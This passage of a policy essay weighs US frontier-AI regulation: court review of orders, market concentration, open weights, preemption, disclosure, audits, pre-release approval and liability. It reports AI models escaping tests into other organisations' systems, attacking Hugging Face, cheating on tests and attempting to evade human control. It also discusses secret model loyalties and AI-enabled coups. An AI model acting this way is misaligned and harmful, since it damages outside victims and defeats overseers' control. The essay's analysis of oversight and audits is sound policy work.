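A law also needs to state that a court can suspend an order before reaching a final decision. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, government lawyers argued that the Washington court had no such power because the 2018 act didn't expressly grant it. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges found little precedent to guide them, so the first challenge to a new power may be especially slow. Even a quick ruling doesn't guarantee protection. The Civil Rights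 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the same judges compared interference in wartime purchasing with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and left the designation in force. Judges may be just as reluctant to intervene when officials say a model threatens national security.

An expiry date would have helped in that case. The March designations had no end date. If they had lapsed after 90 days, the Pentagon would have had to defend them again at the start of June, including the claim about disabling Claude that it later largely abandoned.

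For emergencies, a law could let an order take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirms it on the basis of written reasons. A dangerous model would stay blocked while the judge considered the case. At $100 million a week, a wrongful order would cost the developer $200 million, rather than $2.6 billion over a 26-week case. The law would also have to forbid a second order without new evidence, because an administrator could otherwise reissue the first one every two weeks.

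## Does the measure concentrate power?

A measure can leave advanced AI in fewer hands even if every official who runs it is honest. The argument that frontier measures do this has three premises:

1. Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.
2. Limits on research freeze the current ranking, because followers can no longer catch up.
3. Once only a few developers remain, the government can control all advanced AI by controlling those companies.

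If all three are true, a measure gives a few companies power over the market and then gives the state power over those companies. Some critics think the leading companies want the first result. When Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

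### Fixed costs and small companies

Suppose a law requires audits, security work and testing that cost each covered developer $30 million a year. The table gives this cost as a share of revenue under three versions of the law. In the phased version, a developer pays 6% of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full $30 million.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million | Phased in above $500 million |
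|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | none | none |
| $500 million | 6% | 6% | none |
| $750 million | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| $50 billion | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Without an exemption, the largest company would hardly notice the cost, while the smallest would probably have to close or sell itself. The exemption solves this problem but creates a cliff at $500 million of revenue. A company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit would need another $150 million of sales to earn back the $30 million, so until its revenue reached $650 million, it would make less profit than it would just below the threshold.

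Such a company might stop growing or sell itself to a larger one. A buyer that already employs auditors and security staff could avoid much of the extra $30 million, so the company would be worth more to the buyer than to its current owners. An exemption meant to protect competition could therefore encourage takeovers.

Phasing in the cost removes the cliff, because each extra dollar of revenue then adds 6 cents of compliance cost and 20 cents of profit. But an audit has to be done in full, so the government could require the full work from everyone and refund part of the cost, or a public body such as CAISI could do the testing and charge fees in proportion to revenue. Either method would also let the law cover a small developer doing dangerous work, which an exemption would miss.

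A fixed maximum fine also burdens small companies more than large ones. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that six members of Congress released in June, would make developers liable for up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A year of maximum fines would take 73% of the revenue of a $500 million company but only 0.7% of the revenue of a $50 billion one. A maximum set as a share of revenue would deter both.

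The first premise is weaker at the frontier, where chips cost far more than compliance. A newcomer with a $5 billion budget would spend 0.6% of it on the $30 million duty, which is unlikely to make it give up. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research that found the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly. If that is right, the number of frontier developers may stay small even without regulation. Fixed costs do the most harm to companies that build cheaper or more specialised models, so a broad law concentrates the market more than one that covers only frontier work.

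### Do limits freeze the ranking?

How a limit affects competition depends on how lawmakers define the limit. In this invented example, three developers use different amounts of computing power for research.

| | Leader | Second | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Each frozen at today's level | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Each cut by half | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Common cap of 60 | 60 | 60 | up to 60 |

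Under the freeze, the newcomer can never have more than a fifth of the leader's research computing. Halving everyone's computing preserves that ratio. Under the common cap, the leader loses the most, and the newcomer can match the leader if it can pay for the chips. The second premise is therefore true of the first two limits and false of the third.

Some opponents of pacing say it would let China catch up and also stop smaller American companies from catching up. A limit that restricts every American developer and no Chinese one can do both. A common cap near the frontier would avoid the second problem, because smaller companies could keep growing until they reached the cap.

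Leading companies would keep some advantages under a common cap. They already have customers and sales contracts, and a newcomer usually needs a clearly better model to win those customers over. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies also build frontier models, responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. When the leaders agree on a limit, lawmakers should check that it would let another company catch up.

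### One lever over all advanced AI

A government can put pressure on a few companies more easily than on many. When a single order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, customers could still use models from OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the same order would have removed the most advanced AI from the market.

A government can already exert similar influence through the chip supply, because very few companies make the most advanced chips. Curl and Rozenshtein note that this concentration helps export controls but also leaves the supply chain vulnerable. They advise judging concentration separately at each layer of the industry. For example, a rule could leave thousands of competing AI applications while reducing the number of companies whose models they all depend on.

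Having more developers can also make AI safer. If one company's system behaves unexpectedly, another company may notice the problem. A mistake by one of many companies is also likely to do less damage than a mistake by a dominant one. But competition can lead developers to cut spending on safety, and dozens of companies are harder for a regulator to monitor than three.

Companies can also put pressure on the state. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power. A measure that drives out smaller developers could therefore weaken its own enforcement a few years later, when the remaining companies have more influence over the regulator.

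The third premise is a good reason to preserve several developers and divide authority over them. It is a weaker reason to have no such authority, because the government would still have its control over chips and purchasing, and the companies alone would decide what to do with their most capable models.

### The gap between internal and public models

Doing nothing could concentrate power more than regulation would. The Institute for Progress describes how this might happen if a leading company automates its research. The company's models would improve faster, and it would use the best ones internally while the public had older ones. As the gap widened, the company could gain a great deal of economic power, or significant advantages in areas such as hacking and persuasion. The institute calls these risks speculative, but notes that companies have often sought and used imbalances of power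 in harmful ways.

The gap can widen even if the company releases its models as promptly as before. If AI research became ten times as fast, a six-week delay like that of Claude Mythos Preview would leave the public behind by 60 weeks of progress at today's rate. On Epoch AI's index, where the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, the gap would grow from 1.6 points to 16.

Companies have a strong reason to release their models, since they earn nothing from a model that customers can't use. This reason is weaker if a company's best model is worth more for doing the company's own research than for selling to customers. A company with too few chips for both uses might keep that model to itself and sell an older one.

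Some safety measures would widen the gap between the AI that developers use internally and the AI available to the public. A 30-day hold before release still lets the developer use the model internally. If research ran at ten times today's speed, the hold would put the public another 300 days behind, measured at today's rate of progress. Extending the hold to internal use would avoid this, as would the Institute for Progress's proposed rule to move computing power from internal research to customers.

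The most extreme form of this danger is a seizure of power. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, says the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even established democracies could be at risk. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It gives three reasons why such AI would make coups easier, and frontier measures can affect all three.

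| Risk factor | Measure that could reduce it | Measure that could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders | Published rules on whom a model obeys, with outside checks | A power for officials to change those rules in secret |
| Secret loyalties that are hard to detect | Embedded evaluators who can examine training | Secrecy rules that keep evaluators out |
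| Exclusive access to the most capable AI | Access for several independent institutions | A release ban that leaves internal use alone |

The first risk factor matters because a coup normally needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. If a company published an account of how its model should behave, outsiders could more easily notice a model that puts its owner above the law. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require developers to publish such accounts, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do voluntarily. But a company could still train its model to follow different rules from the ones it published, so evaluators would have to examine the training itself to find a secret loyalty.

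Heads of state are among the people likely to plot a seizure of power, so taking the most capable AI away from companies and giving it to a president wouldn't remove the danger. Courts, legislatures and other institutions would need access to comparable AI, or at least enough expert help to understand what the president's systems were doing.

People outside a company also need to know how much more capable its internal models are than its public ones. The Institute for Progress wants developers to publish this gap but doesn't recommend a legal duty to do so. Voluntary disclosure is too weak, because the company with the largest gap has the most reason not to publish it. A law could require developers to report the size of the gap publicly, on a common scale, without making them reveal how they built their internal models.

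The case for regulating automated research to prevent concentration of power depends on that research becoming much faster, which experts dispute. Even so, measuring the gap would take little effort and would show whether it was growing. A government could then restrict internal use if the gap became dangerous.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken a leading company's hold on the market because anyone can run them without its permission. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry replied with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories.

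The signatories argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and among makers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can adapt an open model and keep control of their data, so they depend less on one supplier. The signatories also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and asked policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions.

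Many signatories had a commercial interest in open-weight AI. Tom's Hardware noted that all the model developers on the early list of signatories, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), while Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's absence led to accusations that it wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei rejected these accusations in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement, Anthropic agreed with much of the letter and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US AI companies without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It wanted to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed,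 but not for less capable ones.

The security case against some open releases is that developers can't withdraw the weights, monitor their use or easily stop people from removing safeguards. The letter's signatories accepted that released weights are beyond the developer's control, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have. This argument is good in cybersecurity but weaker in biology, where Anthropic worries that attackers would have a large advantage.

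The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the July intrusion into Hugging Face didn't involve open-weight models. Closed models are therefore not safe by default. But OpenAI could stop running its models after the intrusion, whereas nobody could have recalled every copy of an open-weight model.

The letter's signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But waiting for proof of harm is too late when a release can't be reversed and the harm could be a pandemic. Testing the most capable models before release, and blocking only those that substantially help with biological weapons, would leave most of the competition from open models in place. The tests would still affect open models more, because an open model has to be safe even after users have removed its safeguards. Public funding for the tests would keep their cost from falling hardest on small developers.

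Protecting open-weight models helps to prevent a monopoly over existing AI, but it would do little to stop one company from pulling far ahead through automated research. A hospital can download a model that is three months behind the best public one, which is good enough for many purposes. But it can't download the model that a company uses internally for its own research, and even if it could, it wouldn't have enough chips to compete.

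### One national project or several developers

A government could merge the leading developers' frontier work into a single national project, much like the one that built the first American atomic bombs. The project would end the race between domestic companies and leave the government with one set of model weights to guard. Curl and Rozenshtein note that people who worry about China may favour "national champions", a few well-funded companies that could match foreign rivals. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan rejected that argument for tolerating consolidation in AI.

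The choice between a single project and several developers depends partly on whether one accident could cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of catastrophically losing control of a model. With three independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, so a single project would lower the risk by about 9 percentage points. If merging the developers raised the risk of an equally bad seizure of power by more than that, the country would be worse off.

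Several developers do better than one when they can catch each other's mistakes. If each of three developers independently has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw in a common safety method, the chance that at least one will notice it is 97%. A national project could create separate teams to check its work, but they would answer to the same leaders and might hesitate to report bad news.

The project would also give its leaders exclusive access, which makes an AI-enabled coup easier. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state could build more powerful AI models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Mishcon de Reya replies that this argument is about the wrong state having the capability, not about safety. A democratic government also needs limits on its own access, because its officials may abuse a monopoly.

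Some benefits of centralisation don't require a merger. The Institute for Progress wants government bodies to agree on standards for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Several companies could then use the same protections while staying separately owned. A common limit on research could also slow the domestic race without putting one person in charge of all the models. A national project would be easier to justify if companies repeatedly failed to meet such standards and a single failure could be catastrophic.

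### Federal preemption of state law

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The alternative is a federal minimum, or floor, which lets states require more.

Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following many different state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law must override state laws because a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also warned of a patchwork when they proposed uniform national standards in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

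A patchwork of state laws could itself concentrate the market. If 20 states each imposed separate duties costing $3 million a year, a developer would pay $60 million a year, which is 12% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.12% for one with $50 billion. States can lower this cost by copying each other, as New York did when it adopted California's definitions. If each state after the first added only $300,000, the total would be $8.7 million, or 1.7% of the smaller company's revenue.

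Preemption reduces this cost by giving Congress and federal officials more control. If they set weak rules or fail to update them, states can't fill the gap. The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though not laws on their use. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. If AI's hacking abilities kept doubling every five months, they would grow about 150-fold before states could regulate development again.

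The draft would at least have divided enforcement by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, so a president who wanted to protect a favoured company couldn't have stopped every case. It would have done less to preserve developers' existing duties under state law. According to a document from Representative Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but simply preempted a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

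In June, Amodei opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and wanted it to leave states free to act on matters such as child safety. By November, he had moved towards a federal floor, writing that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept more preemption on child safety, deepfakes and content labelling, but only the narrowest kind for frontier AI. Mowshowitz has the better case on concentration, because the power to restrict frontier developers, unlike power over those other matters, could let a single government control all advanced AI.

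People already disagree over who may override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

Congress could make state AI rules more consistent without taking away the states' powers. It could set common definitions and a single reporting form, and require states to accept that form wherever their requirements match the federal ones. States could still add stronger safeguards, so weak federal rules would not limit protection across the whole country. Companies would save most of the cost of duplicate paperwork.

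### The features that decide the result

Two laws can cover the same five developers, yet one can concentrate power while the other limits it. Suppose the first requires approval only before release, makes each company pay for its own tests, freezes each company's research computing at its current level and lets a single federal official decide. The leader keeps its computing advantage and can use its best model internally while everyone else waits for its release. The second law applies the same tests to internal use, charges fees in proportion to revenue and sets the same cap on research computing for every company. It also lets judges review the official's orders and allows states to enforce the rules. Under this law, a smaller developer can still catch up, and no single official controls every model.

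Which of these features matters most depends on how much automated research speeds up progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the law has to cover internal use, because a few weeks of exclusive access could give one company an enormous advantage. If progress stays near today's rate, those weeks matter much less, and the greater danger is that high fixed costs or broad limits on open-weight models will drive out competitors. Dividing authority among officials, courts and states is worthwhile in either case, because a government can misuse control over a few developers.

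## Applying the tests to disclosure, auditing, approval and liability

Most current laws and proposals on frontier AI rely on disclosure, auditing, approval before release or liability, alone or in combination.

### Disclosure duties

Under a disclosure law, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out the dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report serious incidents within a set time.

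California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes all of these duties and protects employees who report dangers. They could reveal problems that no published framework would. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

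New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also has a 72-hour deadline. Unlike the two state laws, it would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers could redact what they publish, but they would have to explain each redaction and send the official an unredacted copy.

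The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report a long list of events within seven days, but it does not require a framework. The list includes attempts by a model to evade human control, attempted theft of weights, evidence that a model can do much of the work of AI research unprompted, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm.

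A developer that hid an incident for 30 days would risk a fine of up to $1 million in California. It would risk up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because both bills count each day as a separate violation. The largest of these fines is only about 0.1% of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing this year.

Neither federal bill appears to have got past committee by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still in committee on 9 September, and its *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the AI Incident Reporting Act went to committee on 25 June and was still there on 20 July. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends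 on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Which incidents officials would hear about

Several companies have disclosed incidents in 2026 without a clear legal duty to do so. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, by late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test and into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident. The table shows how the four texts would probably apply to these and other events. It treats New York's law as if it were in force.

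| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face (July) | Probably not reportable | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, if the rules cover unreleased models |
| Claude models escape from tests | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if covered |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot (September) | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, if covered |
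| OpenAI finds that Astra has "Critical" hacking ability | Not as an incident | Not as an incident | Yes, as a dangerous capability |
| A thief copies a model's weights but injures nobody (invented) | No | Yes | Yes |

The state laws miss most of these events because they cover stolen weights and loss of control only when someone is injured. Their separate category for deceptive models requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that models cheating on a test showed no such increase.

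The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition but doesn't define "loss of control". A developer might say that it never lost control of an agent that its monitoring system caught within 15 minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that such terms can stay unsettled for a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

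The AI Incident Reporting Act would reveal the most, but it has gaps too. The commerce secretary would decide which models it covers, and could leave out research models that a company doesn't plan to sell. The bill also exempts some behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test. That makes sense for a test designed to elicit lying, but the exemption shouldn't cover a model that leaves a hacking test and attacks a real company.

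Under both federal bills, incident reports are confidential, so "bring to light" mostly means telling officials. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress only anonymous, combined figures each year from 2028. Neither bill's reporting duty includes telling an organisation that a model has entered its systems, although two of the companies affected by Anthropic's models did not know until Anthropic told them. A duty to warn victims would add little burden.

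The AI Incident Reporting Act also limits how reports can be used. Officials could use a report to respond to a danger, but not to regulate or punish the developer, and nobody could use it as evidence in court. Victims could still sue, but would have to prove their case from other sources. These limits give developers a reason to report honestly, and the exchange is fair as long as officials can act on urgent risks. The limits become a problem if the reports show that a developer is persistently careless, because a regulator would have to find the same facts again by other means.

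Disclosure is only modestly effective. It helps officials learn about dangers, but someone must still act to reduce them, and Amodei argued in June that transparency alone was no longer enough. It is well targeted, since a harmless developer above the threshold mostly loses some staff time. It hardly slows diffusion, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. The burden is low, and records of stolen weights or hacking incidents would be useful even if automated research proved harmless.

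Whether disclosure is fair depends on the minimum standards. Without them, the company that promises most and searches hardest for problems has the most to lose. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would help, especially if they included a duty to search test records for escapes. Disclosure gives officials little power to misuse, although a hostile official could still overwhelm a critic with demands for documents. It concentrates power only slightly, through the fixed costs of compliance, and it could reduce concentration if developers also had to report how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

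### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor compares a developer's account with its records, systems and staff. The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of auditor. One is an outside auditor that every large developer would hire once a year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. This auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay couldn't depend on what it found.

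The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", or verifier, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. It would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about any model it found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

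The bill's definition of "good enough" safeguards is weak because they would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the safeguards pass, even if another $100 million of safety work would have removed most of the danger. A better standard would also require any precaution that costs much less than the harm it prevents.

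The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, so the verifier would still face pressure to be lenient.

Delay is the main weakness of periodic audits. If problems start at random times, an annual audit finds them after six months on average, and a half-yearly one after three. If AI's hacking abilities keep doubling every five months, they will more than double during that six-month wait. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem within days.

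Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, committed Anthropic to them, and wrote in November that they had begun work. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share its outlook, and each one is another insider who could leak secrets or weights. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with the first problem but make the second worse, because each evaluator would then know several companies' secrets.

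### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of outside auditing, because METR did several in one year with different levels of access. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version and later sent a revised one, which METR also reviewed. In May, METR (2026) described the same process for a section on automated research. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised version. This suggests that an outside reviewer can influence what a developer publishes, even without legal power.

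METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction was therefore not a serious obstacle in this pilot, but it had become one by November.

| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
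|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment risk (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research (November) | About 15 interviews and eleven weeks with internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

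The September review was much more like a second opinion than an audit. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR did the work unpaid and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. Such a review can find mistakes in the developer's reasoning but is unlikely to reveal information the developer left out.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who read only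 that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would have missed the most important point, that a more capable model would remove the main reason for reassurance.

The November work shows what an auditor gains from seeing private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false.

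METR still could not settle how much of the speedup came from AI. Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Better access might not have been enough, because the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. An auditor can usually establish whether a company ran a test or followed a procedure, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without AI or whether a model has hidden aims.

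Anthropic's redactions didn't prevent METR from publishing its main conclusions or saying whether the missing evidence mattered to those conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders had to trust its judgement. If the missing details would have helped other developers move faster, as Anthropic said, publishing everything could have increased the risk the audit was meant to measure.

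A government can deal with this by having officials read the full version. The FRONTIER Act nearly does so, but two of its provisions conflict over the annual audit. Its audit clause gives officials a redacted report, while its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send them the full text. Congress should make clear that the general rule applies, and let a second auditor check the redacted evidence when the first auditor says that evidence was decisive.

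### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of controls that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to stop it from hacking other systems
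- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord as written covers internal use better than a release rule would. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

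A company could comply with the accord by choosing a lenient auditor, and the public might never find out. The accord is most useful as a template. It mentions that the measures might eventually become law, and the leading companies would find it harder to oppose a law requiring outside auditors because they have already accepted them in principle.

Auditing is moderately effective, and more so if auditors are embedded and someone has the power to act on what they find. The FRONTIER Act targets auditing well by reserving continuous assessment for the largest developers and covering their internal use of models. Auditing slows diffusion only if a release has to wait for the auditor. The direct cost is small. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 2.5 full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Ten embedded evaluators at each of five companies would cost $17.5 million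 a year, at the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI.

Voluntary auditing is unfair to careful developers. Anthropic's invitation to METR, for example, led to published criticism that a more secretive company would have avoided. Requiring audits of every large developer would solve this. If auditors can't block a model, the system gives a government little power to misuse directly, though officials could pressure auditors through their licences. Auditing could also help limit concentrated power, since auditors with access to a company are among the few outsiders who might notice if its best models secretly served its leaders.

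### Approval before release

Governments can control releases through a licence, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it, or a veto, which allows the release unless the authority objects. Anthropic's June proposal is closer to a veto. A developer would test its model, publish a summary of the results and have an independent evaluator review them. If the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could block it, or deter its release with fines that rise for repeat offences. Amodei also wanted officials to be able to reverse a release, according to Axios.

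The effect of a missed deadline matters as much as a measure's legal form. The Institute for Security and Technology examined another framework, in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block the release, and a developer can release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. If developers submitted 25 models a year and CAISI could evaluate only 10 in time, the other 15 would reach the public without a finished evaluation. If the law instead made those 15 wait, the staff shortage would delay developers and their customers. A reasonable compromise is to allow most models to be released at the deadline but hold any that score above a set level on a quick first test.

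The Trump administration prefers self-regulation. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and later, after the September accord, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. His suspicion of Anthropic's motives doesn't show whether the proposal would work. Self-policing is least convincing when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI acted afterwards, but a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such attacks.

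Other critics worry that blocking powers will fall into the wrong hands or slow useful products. These objections are stronger, and the answer to them depends on the law's safeguards. A narrower power might also address them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", and each order would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the secretary replaced or renewed it. But a government that waits until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late to prevent it, especially if the danger comes from open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

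Approval at release also does not cover internal use. A developer may already have used the model to help train its successor before asking for permission, and a company that never sold the model would not need permission at all.

Amodei compared his proposal with the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. The rules for aeroplanes and drugs cover the gap, because a manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype before any passenger boards it, and a drug company needs permission to test a new drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a company gives a new model access to its research systems or the internet. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could reach development and internal use, but only if officials already knew about the danger. Amodei has moved in the same direction with the November outline, which includes embedded evaluators and limits on AI-driven self-improvement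 that would both apply before a release.

Approval is therefore effective against criminals who misuse released models, particularly open-weight ones, but does little about models that escape during testing. It is well targeted if it is limited to a few catastrophic risks and the tests can distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones. It does worse on diffusion than the other three measures because it could delay every model. It could also be the most expensive if the risk proves small. If new models would bring $400 billion of benefits a year, as in the earlier example, delaying all of them by one month would cost about $33 billion.

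A common set of tests is fair to cautious developers because careless rivals must also wait for the results. Approval is the easiest of the four measures to misuse, since an official can do great damage to a company just by refusing or delaying it. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that danger in one respect, by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Approval does badly on concentration if it applies only at release, because the developer alone has its best model for as long as the wait lasts.

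### Liability: fault or strict?

Liability applies after harm has occurred. A victim sues the developer, shows that its model caused the harm, and receives compensation. The developer anticipates such lawsuits and takes more care. Under fault-based liability, known as negligence, the victim must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took those precautions.

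Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $20 million in losses on average. Both negligence and strict liability can give the developer a reason to take it. Under negligence, however, a developer that has taken the precaution pays nothing if the accident still happens, although the remaining risk costs the public $10 million on average. If releasing the model is worth only $6 million to the developer after the cost of the precaution, the developer will still release it. Strict liability would stop the release, because the developer would expect to pay $10 million in damages on average.

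Strict liability also spares victims from having to prove negligence. That is hard to prove in frontier AI, because victims can't easily find out how a company trained a model and courts have no settled idea of what a reasonable developer does. But developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring, so if they pay for all the harm, they may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Developers of open-weight models would be most exposed to liability, because they can't supervise users or withdraw the model.

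A sensible division would be strict liability for what a model does on its own, such as the July intrusion, and fault-based liability for crimes that other people commit with it. When a model acts on its own, the developer is usually the only party that could have prevented the harm.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out when liability works better than regulation and when it works worse. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it costs little to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. All of this applies to frontier AI, except perhaps the low cost of running liability. Developers know far more than officials do, but a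 catastrophe could bankrupt them, and the victims of a pathogen made with AI may never learn which model helped the attacker.

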